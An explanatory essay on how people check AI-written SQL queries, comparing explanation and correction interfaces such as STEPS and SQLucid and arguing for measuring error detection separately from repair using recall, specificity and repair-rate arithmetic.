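# Separating explanation from error correction when people check AI outputs in data systems

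## What a person does when checking an AI-written query

Text-to-SQL means turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard database language. A database stores information in tables, like the sheets of a spreadsheet, and a query is a short program that picks out rows, combines tables, counts and sorts. For decades, anyone who wanted an answer had to write the query or find a colleague who could. Large language models now write it in seconds, but the person who asked still has to decide whether it answers the question. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) concluded from a comparison of AI-assisted and hand-written SQL that the work had moved from writing queries to checking them.

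Software can help a person check an AI output by explaining it or by providing a way to correct it. An explanation is anything that helps the person understand the output, such as a plain-language account of the query's steps, a confidence score or the source text behind an answer. A correction interface is the set of controls for changing the output, such as an editor, menus, editable steps or a chat. Many tools put both in one window, and their designers judge the tools by how often the final result is right. There is disagreement over whether that measure is enough or whether designers should also measure separately whether people notice wrong outputs. The same dispute arises where AI extracts facts from documents or runs data pipelines, but most of the experiments concern SQL.

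### A question, six orders and a tie

A shop keeps its sales in a table named `orders`:

| order_id | customer | order_date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 2 March |
| 2 | Ben | 3 March |
| 3 | Ana | 5 March |
| 4 | Cleo | 5 March |
| 5 | Ben | 8 March |
| 6 | Dev | 9 March |

The sales manager wants to send a voucher to the shop's best customer, and to everyone in first place if there is a tie. She types "Which customer placed the most orders?" and the AI writes this:

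```sql
SELECT customer, COUNT(*) AS orders_placed
FROM orders
GROUP BY customer
ORDER BY orders_placed DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

`FROM` names the table. `GROUP BY` gathers each customer's orders into one pile, and `COUNT(*)` counts the pile. `ORDER BY ... DESC` sorts the customers from the highest count to the lowest, and `LIMIT 1` keeps the top row and discards the rest. The result is a single row:

| customer | orders_placed |
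|---|---|
| Ana | 2 |

Ben also placed two orders but gets no voucher. SQL doesn't specify the order of tied rows, so the same query might return Ben instead of Ana on another day.

AI-written queries can leave out tied results. *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (Zhang, Roy and Yang, 2027) tested DecoVal, a system that splits a query into smaller parts for checking. One of the wrong queries in the study used `LIMIT 1` to find the subject with the highest enrollment in each university department, so it listed only one subject where several tied.

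### Silent errors

Nothing about the manager's result looks wrong. She asked for a customer and got one, and the number beside the name is correct. The database raised no error because it checks only that the query is well formed and that the tables and columns exist, and it has no record of what she wanted to know. If she accepts the result, it becomes a silent error, which is a wrong output that runs, looks plausible and gets accepted. The same query returns the right answer when no customers tie for first place, so it can produce months of correct results before the first wrong one.

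Ipeirotis and Zheng found that most of the wrong answers in their study came without a visible failure such as a timeout. This is partly because their tool, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in spring 2025, blocked queries that would not run, so users never saw them. Cleaner evidence comes from *AptMQL-Bench* (2026), a test of queries for MongoDB, a database with its own query language. About 98.5% of the queries from three Claude models ran. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 57% of the questions correctly without the benchmark's background notes and 70% with them, so roughly 28 to 41 of every hundred queries ran but were wrong.

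People wrote queries with silent errors long before AI did. Studies of students' SQL, which Ipeirotis and Zheng review, show learners routinely writing legal queries with contradictory conditions or missing links between tables. But a person writing a query at least has to think about each line, which a person receiving one does not have to do. This problem gets worse as queries get longer. The voucher query has five lines, while Zhang and colleagues print an AI-written query with thirteen named sub-queries and twenty `SELECT` statements. It runs and returns plausible rows but does not answer the question it was written for.

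### Why there is no answer key

Unlike a teacher marking SQL homework, the sales manager has no reference query to compare with the one she is checking, because writing a reference is the job she gave the AI. Zhang and colleagues begin their argument with this point. If she had a trusted reference, software could often prove that the two queries always return the same result, or find data on which they differ, but then she wouldn't need the AI's query.

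Running the query is a weak substitute because it tests the query against only one state of the data, which may not contain the ties, duplicates or missing values that would expose a fault. She can count six orders by hand and see that Ben has been left out, but she couldn't do that with six million.

So the validator, meaning the person or model that decides whether the output is right, has to work from the question, a description of the tables and the candidate query, which nobody has yet accepted or rejected. The question is an imperfect guide too. "Which customer" is singular, and a manager with only one voucher to give might be content with either of two tied customers. Zhang and colleagues therefore define a correct query by what the validator takes the question to mean. In their study, they removed the doubt from the enrollment question by adding that all tied subjects should appear.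 Ipeirotis and Zheng went further and gave participants hints close to SQL, one of which rendered "most orders" as `MAX(COUNT(order_id))`. Experimenters need such precision to mark the answers, but it means that participants, unlike people at work, don't have to notice for themselves that the question has two readings.

### From reading the query to checking the repair

*Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) describes work with generative AI as a cycle in which the user writes a prompt, receives a response and audits it. After the audit, the user may be satisfied, find a mistake, or realise that the request itself needs changing. A user who finds a mistake either repairs the response directly or prompts again. For a database query, dividing the audit and repair into five steps helps: understand, judge, locate, correct and check.

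The manager first works out what the query does. It counts orders per customer, sorts the counts and keeps the first row. She can work this out without judging whether the query is right.

Next she compares what the query does with what she meant. This step is validation, and it ends with her accepting or rejecting the query. She may understand every line and still accept a wrong query because she never considers that there could be a tie. Suppose she does consider it and rejects the query.

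She then has to find the fault. The query counts and sorts correctly, but the error is in `LIMIT 1`. Pointing to the part that is wrong is called localization, and it is useful because the AI, or a colleague, can do very little with "this is wrong" alone.

Now she can correct the query, either by editing it or by telling the AI what to change. An obvious edit is `LIMIT 2`, which returns Ana and Ben, the correct answer for today's table.

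The last step is to check the new version, and here `LIMIT 2` fails. If Ana places a third order tomorrow she leads alone, and the query will still list Ben beside her. A sound repair keeps every customer whose count equals the highest count:

```sql
SELECT customer, COUNT(*) AS orders_placed
FROM orders
GROUP BY customer
HAVING COUNT(*) = (
  SELECT MAX(n)
  FROM (SELECT COUNT(*) AS n
        FROM orders
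        GROUP BY customer) AS counts
);
```

This query returns Ana and Ben today and only Ana tomorrow. It is also harder to read than the query it replaces because it nests queries three levels deep. A repaired query can therefore be harder for a person to check than the original.

An explanation and a correction interface help at different points along the way:

| Step | What an explanation can do | What a correction interface can do |
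|---|---|---|
| Understand | Put the query into plain words | Nothing directly |
| Judge | Bring out a consequence, such as "if customers tie, only one appears" | Nothing directly |
| Locate | Link each phrase to the line of SQL behind it | Let the person select the part to change |
| Correct | Show what the faulty line does now | Carry out the change |
| Check | Describe the new version | Show what changed and run it again |

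The table lists what each can do, though a given tool may do less. "Counts each customer's orders and shows the top one" is an accurate explanation of the faulty query, but it repeats the fault in plain language by showing only one customer even when several tie. A manager who has not thought of ties will accept it.

### The four cells and the measures built on them

Every validation falls into one of four cells, according to whether the output was right and what the validator decided:

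| | Validator rejects | Validator accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is wrong** | Caught error | Silent error |
| **Output is right** | False alarm | Sound acceptance |

Suppose a validator looks at 100 candidate queries that all run and look plausible. Of these, 40 are wrong and 60 are right. She rejects 30 of the wrong ones and accepts 54 of the right ones.

Recall is the share of wrong outputs that the validator rejects, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The ten that the validator accepts are silent errors. Accepting wrong AI outputs is also called over-reliance, and its rate is one minus recall, here 25%.

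Specificity is the share of correct outputs that the validator accepts, here 54 of 60, or 90%. It has to be read alongside recall, because a validator can get perfect recall by rejecting every output, or perfect specificity by accepting every output, without checking any of them.

Localization is the share of caught errors for which the validator points to the faulty part of the query. If she catches 30 errors and points to the faulty part for 24 of them, her localization is 80%.

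Repair rate is the share of rejected wrong outputs that end up correct after revision. If 18 of the 30 do, the repair rate is 60%.

End-to-end accuracy is the share of final results that are right once explanation, validation and correction have all done their work. Three groups add up to it: the right outputs she accepted (54), the wrong outputs she caught and repaired (18), and those false alarms that survive a needless correction and come out right anyway (say three of the six). The total is 75 of 100, against 60 before she began. In general the gain from repairing wrong outputs equals

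share of outputs that are wrong × recall × repair rate,

or 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.18 in this case. Of the 25 results that remain wrong, ten are errors she never noticed, twelve are errors she noticed and failed to fix, and three were right until someone changed them.

Researchers can fill in the four cells because they have a reference query that the participants don't see. A company observing its own staff can count acceptances and rejections, which gives only the column totals. Without reference queries, it cannot tell which of the accepted queries were wrong.

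### How often the queries are wrong

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, do have reference queries. The usual score is execution accuracy, which gives the AI's query a point if it returns the same result as the reference query on the same database. Like any check based on a single run, this can pass a wrong query. The `LIMIT 1` query, for example, would earn the point on a test database without a tie.

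AI systems score poorly on hard material. *BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024, since revised) is a benchmark built from questions and tables from three private data warehouses, the large stores in which organisations pool their records. Its databases average about 100 tables and 870 columns, often with cryptic names and undeclared links between tables. The best systems, AI agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, answered 10.8% of the questions correctly. With human-written hints, such as which tables to use and how to join them, accuracy rose to 30.1%. *NIFT-SQL* (November 2026) still gives 10.8% as the top result on the benchmark's current release.

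GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, but later models still get most queries wrong on benchmarks like these. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna write queries for 270 questions from one part of BEAVER, and 46 (about 17%) were right. This figure is not directly comparable with the 10.8% because they drew equal numbers of questions from nine categories. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026), which covers 2,241 real statistical tables, reports 10% execution accuracy for GPT-6 on its English questions, many of which are not very complex.

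Results on other tests are very different. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *MEM-SQL*, cite a score of 83.4% for a leading system on BIRD, an older benchmark whose databases average about seven tables. Systems can also score highly on large databases. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* uses business databases that often have more than 1,000 columns, and Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, describe an agent that had reached 94.15% on one version of it by February 2026. That agent works through a semantic layer, a catalogue that links business terms to the tables and columns behind them. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) cautions that the catalogue holds knowledge about each database that simpler systems did not have. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on how much someone has already written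 down about the data, and an organisation cannot infer its own error rate from a leaderboard.

The reliability of a validator's decisions depends on how often the system she is checking is wrong. Suppose the validator above, with recall of 75% and specificity of 90%, checks 1,000 queries from a system that is right 10.8% of the time. She accepts about 320, of which about 223, or 70%, are wrong. If the system is right 94% of the time, she accepts 861, of which only 15 are wrong, but about two thirds of the queries she rejects are correct. These figures assume that she checks both sets equally well. She would probably do worse on the first, where the queries are likely to be longer and harder to read.

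## The case for explaining and correcting in one interface

Designers who put explanation and correction in one interface start from what the user wants. The sales manager wants the vouchers to reach the right customers, and checking the query is only one step toward that. If she finds that the query drops ties, but the tool only lets her accept or reject it, she still doesn't have the right list of customers. These designers therefore judge a tool by its end-to-end accuracy.

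They also expect people to read an explanation more carefully when they can change it. Reading takes effort, and Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, argued from earlier research that people ignore explanations when the benefit is unclear. An editable explanation takes less effort to use because the user doesn't have to work out which of a separate set of controls applies to what she has learned. Kulesza and colleagues expected explanations without a means of correction to frustrate people, who would see the fault but not know how to act on it. If people do read more carefully when they can make changes, a correction interface indirectly helps them judge a query as well as repair it.

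A correction also has to change the right part of the query. If the manager types "you forgot about ties" into a chat, the AI must infer which part she means and what should replace it. She can supply both by editing the line of the explanation that describes the faulty part. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents STEPS, a tool built on this principle. STEPS rewrites only the part of the query that corresponds to the edited line, which lowers the risk of breaking something that was already right.

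### Explanatory debugging

The idea is older than AI-written SQL. Kulesza and colleagues worked on software that learns from examples how to sort things for people, such as junk mail or songs. Users usually correct such software by relabeling its mistakes and hoping it learns the right thing from them. In explanatory debugging, the user instead sees and corrects the reasons behind a prediction.

Kulesza and colleagues set conditions for both explanation and correction. The explanation should be true to the model and include everything the model uses, without overwhelming the reader. The user should be able to act on the explanation and undo what she has done. The system must apply her changes and show her the effect of each one, however small.

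Their prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and sorts messages into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. For each folder it multiplies the share of known messages already there by the probability of every word in the new message, given that folder. The folder with the larger product wins. The probability of a word is

(occurrences of the word in the folder + p) ÷ (occurrences of all words in the folder + the sum of every word's p),

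where p is a small number, normally 1, that stops a word the folder has never contained from reducing the whole product to zero. Suppose the model knows ten words, which occur 100 times in the hockey folder, and "canadian" accounts for four of those. Its probability is 5 ÷ 110, or about 4.5%. EluciDebug draws this as a bar, and the user can drag the bar upwards, which raises p for that word. With p at 11 the probability becomes 15 ÷ 120, or 12.5%, as if the model had seen "canadian" ten more times in hockey messages. The bar is both the explanation and the control, so nothing has to translate the user's correction into a change to the model.

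Kulesza and colleagues tested the prototype on 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version without explanations in which they could only file messages. Everyone started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones and had half an hour to make the predictions as accurate as possible. The researchers scored the predictions using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a folder lacks messages that belong there or contains messages that don't. The EluciDebug group reached 0.85 and the other group 0.77, although EluciDebug users labelled an average of only 47 messages each, compared with 182 in the other group.

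EluciDebug's model started with only ten words. When Kulesza and colleagues retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, the group that had only filed messages scored higher, at 0.94 to 0.87. Correcting reasons achieved more per action, but a large number of easily made labels could outweigh that advantage.

The EluciDebug group also scored 52% higher on a test of how well they understood the model. That comparison somewhat overstates the tool's benefit, because only they could see a display of the model's important words during the test. More generally, the experiment can't show whether the explanations or the control over words produced the gain, because one group had both and the other had neither. It also didn't measure whether people noticed misfiled messages.

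### Questions and menus

Early interactive text-to-SQL tools gave the user narrower ways to respond. Yao, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Model-based Interactive Semantic Parsing*, presented MISP, which asks the user about uncertain parts of a query. The model builds the query piece by piece, such as by choosing a column and then a condition, and assigns a probability to each choice. When the probability falls below a set threshold, MISP asks the user a yes/no question, such as whether the answer needs to include a particular column. The model continues if the user says yes; otherwise it drops that choice and offers its next best one, up to three times.

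Yao and colleagues first tested this with a simulated user, a script that answered every question correctly by consulting the reference query. On WikiSQL, a collection of fairly simple questions about Wikipedia tables, the 2019 model SQLova had an execution accuracy of 85.3% by itself. With a threshold of 0.95, it reached 93.9% while asking fewer than one question per query. Asking about every piece raised accuracy to 99.1% but required between six and seven questions per query.

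A MISP user never has to read SQL, but she can check only the parts of the query that the model is uncertain about. If the model is confident about `LIMIT 1`, she gets no question about it, and nothing prompts her to consider that several rows might tie for first place.

*DIY* ("Debug-It-Yourself"), a 2021 system by Narechania and colleagues, leaves the search for faults to the user. It shows which words of the question correspond to which parts of the query, along with an explanation of the query and a small, relevant sample of the database. The user can see what each step does to the sample and check the result with a rough calculation. If a column, an operator or a function such as a sum is wrong, she picks another from a drop-down menu.

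The sample lets users calculate an answer by hand, as with the shop's six orders, but it may omit a tie that exists in the full table. Some users were also confused when results from the sample differed from results from the whole database. The menus can only swap one item for another, but the voucher query needs a new condition containing another query. Narechania and colleagues watched 12 people use the tool but reported no completion rates or times, as Tian and colleagues point out in the STEPS paper. Ning and colleagues, who extended their research in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), found that neither MISP nor DIY gave people a significant advantage over writing SQL by hand.

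### How STEPS works

STEPS gives the user more freedom than a menu and more structure than a chat. An AI model first writes a query from the user's question. STEPS then splits the query into its clauses and translates each one into English by fixed rules. `WHERE` becomes "Keep the records where", `SELECT` becomes "Return", and `LIMIT 1` becomes "return the first record". It lists the steps in the order in which a database carries them out, which differs from the order in which people write them. The voucher query would come out roughly like this:

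| Part of the query | Step the manager reads |
|---|---|
| `FROM orders` | 1. In table orders |
| `GROUP BY customer` | 2. Group the records based on the customer |
| `ORDER BY orders_placed DESC LIMIT 1` | 3. Sort the groups by size, largest first, and return the first record |
| `SELECT customer, COUNT(*)` | 4. Return the customer and the number of records |

The translation follows rules, so it describes the query the AI wrote. A language model asked to explain the same query might instead describe what the user wanted.

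The user can rewrite, delete or add steps. STEPS compares the old wording with the new, phrase by phrase. If the user has only replaced a column, table or value, or added or removed a column to return, STEPS makes the same change directly in the SQL. For anything more complicated, it passes the new wording to a second model, which Tian and colleagues trained on 83,000 pairs of descriptions and clauses. In their tests, this model produced exactly the right clause 90.6% of the time. STEPS then reassembles the query, joining any table that a new step mentions and merging clauses that would conflict.

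Suppose the manager reads step 3 and stops at "return the first record". She now has the fault in front of her in English, in a box she can type in. The quickest edit is "return the top 2 records", which becomes `LIMIT 2`, the repair that fails once the tie breaks. A lasting repair takes more work, because STEPS supports only the SQL keywords found in its training collection, and its grammar has no single instruction for "keep everyone tied for first". She would have to describe two queries:

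1. Group the orders by customer, sort the groups by size and return the number of records in the first.
2. Group the orders by customer again, and keep the groups where the number of records is the result of the first query.

She can write all of this without knowing SQL, but she has to think through the query as someone who knows SQL would. The clause-writing model also has to interpret her steps correctly. Some of its failures in the tests came from choosing the wrong kind of clause, such as a `WHERE`, which filters single records, when the step called for a `HAVING`, which filters groups. Repairing the voucher query requires a `HAVING`.

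Tian and colleagues measured how much STEPS could repair with a simulated user who spotted every error and described each correction clearly. They tested it on Spider, a standard set of questions over many databases, with queries from EditSQL, a 2019 model. They scored each query by comparing its clauses with those of the reference query. EditSQL got 57.6% of the queries right by itself. STEPS raised this to 97.9%, while MISP reached 64.4% and DIY 64.7%. STEPS therefore repaired about 95% of the queries EditSQL got wrong. In the formula for the gain from repairs, the simulation fixes recall at 100% and measures the repair rate. Tian and colleagues call the simulation optimistic for this reason and ran their study with real users to compensate.

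### What SQLucid adds

Three people who used STEPS in a pilot had trouble connecting its English steps to the data. They lost time switching between tables to find the columns a step mentioned, and they struggled to picture what happens when a query combines two tables. *SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps the editable steps and adds a fuller interface around them.

When the user points at the name of a table or column in a step, SQLucid opens that table and highlights the column. When she clicks a step's number, SQLucid shows the data after that step. It computes these intermediate results on the whole database, which avoids the disagreement between sample and full results that confused DIY's users. She can also undo and redo her edits.

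Intermediate results probably wouldn't show the manager that Ana and Ben are tied. To show the data after a step, SQLucid writes a temporary query from the steps so far and fills in missing parts with placeholders. After step 2 she would probably see four customers without their counts, since the counting comes later. After step 3 she would see only one row. But if she deleted "and return the first record" from step 3 and generated the query again, she would see the full ranking, with Ana and Ben both on two. She can use the correction interface to investigate in this way, which is perhaps the best practical reason for keeping it next to the explanation, though she has to be suspicious enough to try.

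Tian and colleagues describe the steps as common ground, a term from the study of conversation for what two speakers both know they have understood. The tool shows how it interpreted the question, and the user corrects the interpretation. On this account, understanding an error and correcting it depend on each other, and a tool that separated them would interrupt the exchange.

Later systems have kept explanation and correction together. SQLsynth (2025) does so for creating training data, with people reviewing and repairing pairs of questions and queries with an AI's help. QueryGenie (2025) lets users follow a language model's reasoning while it builds a query and steer the model before it finishes. Outside databases, *Editable XAI* (2026) lets users rewrite the rules that explain a neural network's decisions, and the network adjusts to match.

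### The two user studies

The STEPS and SQLucid studies compared their tools with MISP and DIY in nearly the same way. Each participant used all three tools and had ten minutes with each to work through eight tasks from Spider, two from each of its four difficulty levels. Participants read a description of the task, typed a question in their own words, and then checked and corrected the query that came back. They could skip a task.

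The STEPS study had 24 participants recruited through mailing lists at Purdue University. Ten had never used SQL, ten knew the basics and four wrote it fluently. Participants could look at the SQL but not edit it by hand. The SQLucid study had 30 university students, half of whom had never used SQL. All three tools in that study ran on the same AI model, SmBoP from 2021, and had interfaces in the same style. Both teams had to use either their own version of DIY or a replicated one.

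| Study | Tool | Completed, of 8 | Correct, of 8 | Correct, as a share of completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEPS | MISP | 3.0 | 1.7 | 57% |
| | DIY | 5.4 | 3.5 | 68% |
| | STEPS | 6.7 | 5.7 | 86% |
| SQLucid | MISP | 3.0 | 1.6 | 56% |
| | DIY | 5.4 | 3.5 | 67% |
| | SQLucid | 6.6 | 5.6 | 85% |

(The number of correct tasks in the SQLucid study is an average over the three levels of expertise.)

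These differences are large and appeared in both studies. They come from speed and accuracy in about equal parts. People using STEPS completed about a quarter more tasks than people using DIY, and each completed task was about a quarter more likely to be right. Neither study gives an average time per task. The summary of the STEPS result, almost twice as many correct tasks as DIY and four times as many as MISP, overstates the actual ratios of 1.6 and 3.4.

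The gains were greatest on the hardest queries. Of the two extra-hard tasks in each session, users solved an average of 1.14 with SQLucid, 0.35 with DIY and 0.12 with MISP. Knowledge of SQL made little difference with SQLucid. People who had never used SQL got 5.4 of the eight tasks right, and fluent users got 5.9. This is good evidence that editable English steps let people who don't know SQL do work that would otherwise need an expert.

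Participants also felt more confident in their results. On a seven-point scale, average confidence was 6.42 with SQLucid, 5.29 with DIY and 3.79 with MISP. STEPS also scored higher on confidence than the two tools it was compared with. But about one in seven completed queries was still wrong with SQLucid, and the same was true with STEPS. Participants rated their confidence after each session rather than after each query, so the ratings can't show whether they felt less sure of the wrong ones. Seven of SQLucid's users asked for a confidence score beside each step to help decide where to look.

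A smaller study tested which of SQLucid's features mattered. Eight people used the full tool and versions without the highlighting, the intermediate results or both. They completed 4.9 tasks with the plain steps alone and 6.4 with the full tool. Accuracy on completed tasks rose only slightly, from 81.6% to 84.3%, so the additions seem to have improved speed more than accuracy. Every version let people read and edit the steps, so this study does not separate explanation from correction either.

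### Noticing and fixing in a single score

Neither study scored catching an error separately from fixing it. A participant who accepts the `LIMIT 1` query without noticing a problem gets one incorrect task. So does a participant who sees the tie but submits `LIMIT 2`. Someone who sees the tie and gives up is counted as skipping the task, as is someone who cannot understand the query. Joint scores can therefore hide missed errors, though supporters of combining explanation and correction would answer that none of these participants got the result they needed.

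In the SQLucid study, the tool's first query was correct in 48% of assigned tasks, so a participant who accepted every query unread would have been right about half the time. Tian and colleagues report an improvement from 48% to 85%, but the 85% excludes tasks that participants skipped or never reached. Across all eight tasks, the final figure is about 70%.

If 48% also holds for the tasks that people completed, and nobody spoiled a correct query, then participants repaired about 71% of the wrong ones. If the tasks they left unfinished mostly had a wrong first query, the figure is nearer 64%. Recall, the share of errors they noticed, can't be lower than the share they repaired, because people rarely repair an error they haven't noticed. So SQLucid's users caught most errors, though the queries came from a 2021 model and the databases were small enough for a ten-minute session.

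The same arithmetic is much less informative about whether SQLucid made people better at noticing errors. For DIY the joint figure is about 37%. Its users may have missed most of the errors, or they may have noticed nearly as many as SQLucid's users did but found no menu item that would fix them. Participants' comments in the STEPS study support both explanations. Fourteen of the 24 participants found it hard to understand and validate the queries in MISP or DIY, and 11 complained that DIY's menus limited what they could change.

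Even a user who knows the tool well can accept a wrong query. SQLucid's first author worked through 100 tasks alone, averaging 1.9 minutes each, and got 89 right. Five of the failures came from misunderstandings rather than from the tool's limits. In one, the query searched for people with the citizenship "French", but the database recorded it as "France".

Zhang and colleagues, who built DecoVal to help people judge queries without correcting them, cite STEPS as evidence that explaining the steps helps people validate AI-written SQL more accurately. But STEPS measured the share of completed tasks that ended with a correct query after participants had read and edited the steps. It compared this with results from two tools that offered different explanations and different ways to make corrections. Better validation plausibly explains part of the higher score, but the study did not measure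 it separately.

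## The case for measuring validation on its own

End-to-end accuracy combines noticing errors and fixing them into a single score, so two tools can reach the same score for different reasons. This is one reason to measure validation separately. Others come from several observations about how people and language models check work, made by researchers who were mostly studying something else. Some of these researchers built or recommended tools that combine checking with repair.

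### What "explanation" has come to include

Vocabulary is part of the problem. Gordon and colleagues note that "explanation" now covers many techniques, including ones for evaluating an output and then correcting it. They point to older schemes that labeled the two separately. In 2009 Lim and Dey listed kinds of information that help a user detect an error, such as why a system did something and how certain it is, and put the means of correcting the error under a different heading, "control". A year later Tintarev and Masthoff distinguished transparency (explaining how a system works) from scrutability (letting the user tell the system it is wrong).

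Gordon and colleagues describe this usage without objecting to it. They say that people check AI output to find and repair mistakes, and they want tools to support both. Design guidance also often joins the two. Zhao and Xu (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards*, write that good error handling requires users to understand a system's limits and be able to correct or override it. But when the word covers so much, a finding that "explanations help" could mean that people understood more, caught more errors or repaired more of them.

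In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) objects to the term "self-correction", the usual name for a language model revising its own answer, because it conflates detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. Li tested these abilities separately on three older models, using their own wrong answers to school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong and corrected 27%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% but corrected 29%. Judged by corrections alone, the two models would seem about equally able. However, Li gave the models no correct solutions to judge, so the results don't show whether GPT-3.5 Turbo was good at spotting errors or tended to call any solution wrong.

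### Same accuracy, different errors

The same thing can happen with people and queries. Let p be the share of outputs that are right at the start, and suppose for now that the validator never rejects a right one. Those outputs all stay right, which contributes p to the final accuracy. The remaining share, 1 − p, is wrong, and multiplying it by recall and repair rate gives the gain from repairs, as before. So

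end-to-end accuracy = p + (1 − p) × recall × repair rate.

Final accuracy depends only on the product of recall and repair rate, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. For example, people might use one of two interfaces to check an AI system that gets 60% of its queries right. They have a recall of 0.9 and a repair rate of 0.5 with interface A, and a recall of 0.5 and a repair rate of 0.9 with interface B.

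A: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.78

B: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.78

| Of every 100 queries | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Right from the start | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong, rejected and repaired | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong, rejected, still wrong after the repair | 18 | 2 |
| Wrong and accepted | 4 | 20 |

Both interfaces end at 78%, but A leaves 4% of all outputs as undetected errors and B leaves 20%. A's users need better ways to fix the errors they find. B's users need help noticing errors, and a better editor would do almost nothing for them because they already repair nine in ten of the errors they catch.

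A's advantage depends on how many of its 18 failed repairs users recognise as failures. The sales manager who changes `LIMIT 1` to `LIMIT 2` has caught an error, but if she believes she has fixed it, her new query is also a silent error, and perhaps one that is harder to correct because she thinks the problem is solved. If A's users accepted every failed repair, 22 of every 100 results would be silently wrong, the same number as with B. If they recognised every failure, four would be. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the first verdict alone, so they also need a verdict on the corrected output.

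Failed repairs are common when language models revise answers. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied models that reconsidered their answers to mathematics and science questions, either alone or after seeing answers from other copies of the same model. Across 14 combinations of model, test and method, between 53% and 94% of the revised answers were wrong. On one set of competition problems, 84% of GPT-4.1's revisions were wrong, yet its accuracy rose from 37% to 45% over five rounds of debate. Replacing one wrong answer with another does not lower accuracy, so a modest number of successful corrections was enough to raise it.

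Nilayam and colleagues counted every changed answer as a detected error, although some changes were probably random variation or differences in formatting. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and people repairing SQL may do better or worse than they did. The result is still a good reason not to assume a revised output is right just because somebody found fault with the original.

### What false rejections change

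The formula above assumes perfect specificity, which real validators don't have. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived a more general version for language models that revise their own answers:

final accuracy = p × share of right answers that stay right + (1 − p) × share of wrong answers that become right.

For a person checking queries, the share of wrong answers that become right is recall × repair rate. A right query can stay right in two ways. The validator accepts it, or she rejects it and it survives the needless correction. Calling the share that survives the survival rate, the whole formula becomes

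p × [specificity + (1 − specificity) × survival rate] + (1 − p) × recall × repair rate.

For the validator introduced earlier, who rejected 10% of the right queries and made half of those wrong, this gives 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.45, the same 75% as before. Her false alarms lowered the result by three percentage points.

Mistaken corrections do more damage as the AI improves, because the validator has fewer errors to repair and more right queries to spoil. If a validator leaves 95% of right queries intact and fixes 45% of wrong ones, and the AI is right 94% of the time, accuracy after her checking is 0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.45, or 92%, which is lower than before. Yang and colleagues observed the same effect when they asked GPT-4 Turbo to reconsider its answers to school mathematics problems. It corrected 24% of its wrong answers and spoiled only about 3% of its right ones, but it had far more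 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%.

Repeating the check doesn't always help and can lower accuracy. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the same formula to repeated rounds of revision. If every round makes a share s of the right answers wrong and corrects a share c of the wrong ones, accuracy approaches c ÷ (s + c) wherever it started. With the validator's figures, s is 0.05 and c is 0.45, so the limit is 90%, and a system that began at 94% would get worse with repeated checks while one that began at 60% would improve. A person's rates probably wouldn't stay constant, since the errors left after the first round are likely to be the difficult ones.

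Recall alone is also limited because it doesn't count false rejections. Yang and colleagues found that they could make a model more critical by changing its instructions. When they urged Llama 3 8B to look for errors, the share of wrong answers it corrected rose from 29% to 49%, averaged over three tests, but the share of right answers it kept fell from 91% to 68%. Urging it to be confident had the opposite effect on both. An interface that makes people more suspicious of everything could affect them in the same way.

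Suppose interface A gets its high recall this way, and its specificity is 0.8 while B's is 0.95. If half of the false alarms survive, A ends at 72% accuracy and B at 76.5%. B now has the better final accuracy, but its users still miss five times as many of the AI's errors. An organisation needs all of the separate figures to decide which interface to prefer, because the choice depends on what its errors and delays cost.

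### When someone else does the repair

The sales manager can reject the `LIMIT 1` query because she knows that both customers in a tie should get a voucher, but she may not be able to write the version with nested queries that replaces it. Gordon and colleagues note that people with different expertise need different kinds of support for checking, and give the example of doctors and patients reading the output of the same medical system. A patient may know that a summary has her allergy wrong without knowing what the treatment should be. An experiment that scores only finished repairs would give her no credit for finding the error.

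At work, the person who catches an error needn't be the one who fixes it. Gordon and colleagues suggest that a tool could bring in a colleague or a paid remote worker to inspect or repair an output. Software can also act on a rejection. Zhang and colleagues point out that a text-to-SQL system could use DecoVal's verdict to decide whether to return a query. By contrast, systems that generate several candidates usually return the best one even if all of them are wrong.

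Interfaces A and B give very different results when an expert takes over the repair. Suppose the expert reviews every rejected query and repairs 95% of the wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 78% to about 94% with A, but only to 79% with B, because the expert never sees the 20 wrong queries that B's users accepted. If rejecting a query has no downside except the expert's time, recall limits the accuracy that any later repair can achieve to 96% for A and 80% for B. The expert has more work under A, with 36 wrong queries to repair instead of 20, plus any false alarms.

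It also helps if the validator can correctly say where the fault is. Li asked three models to locate their own errors, then gave each model the location it had named as a hint. With the hint, GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 27% to 16% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29% to 13%. Li concludes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat corrected eight of its 30 errors with a hint and only five without. Wrong locations may have led the other two models to revise the wrong step. Localization therefore needs its own score, because a rejection that gives the wrong location might be less useful to the next person than one that gives no location.

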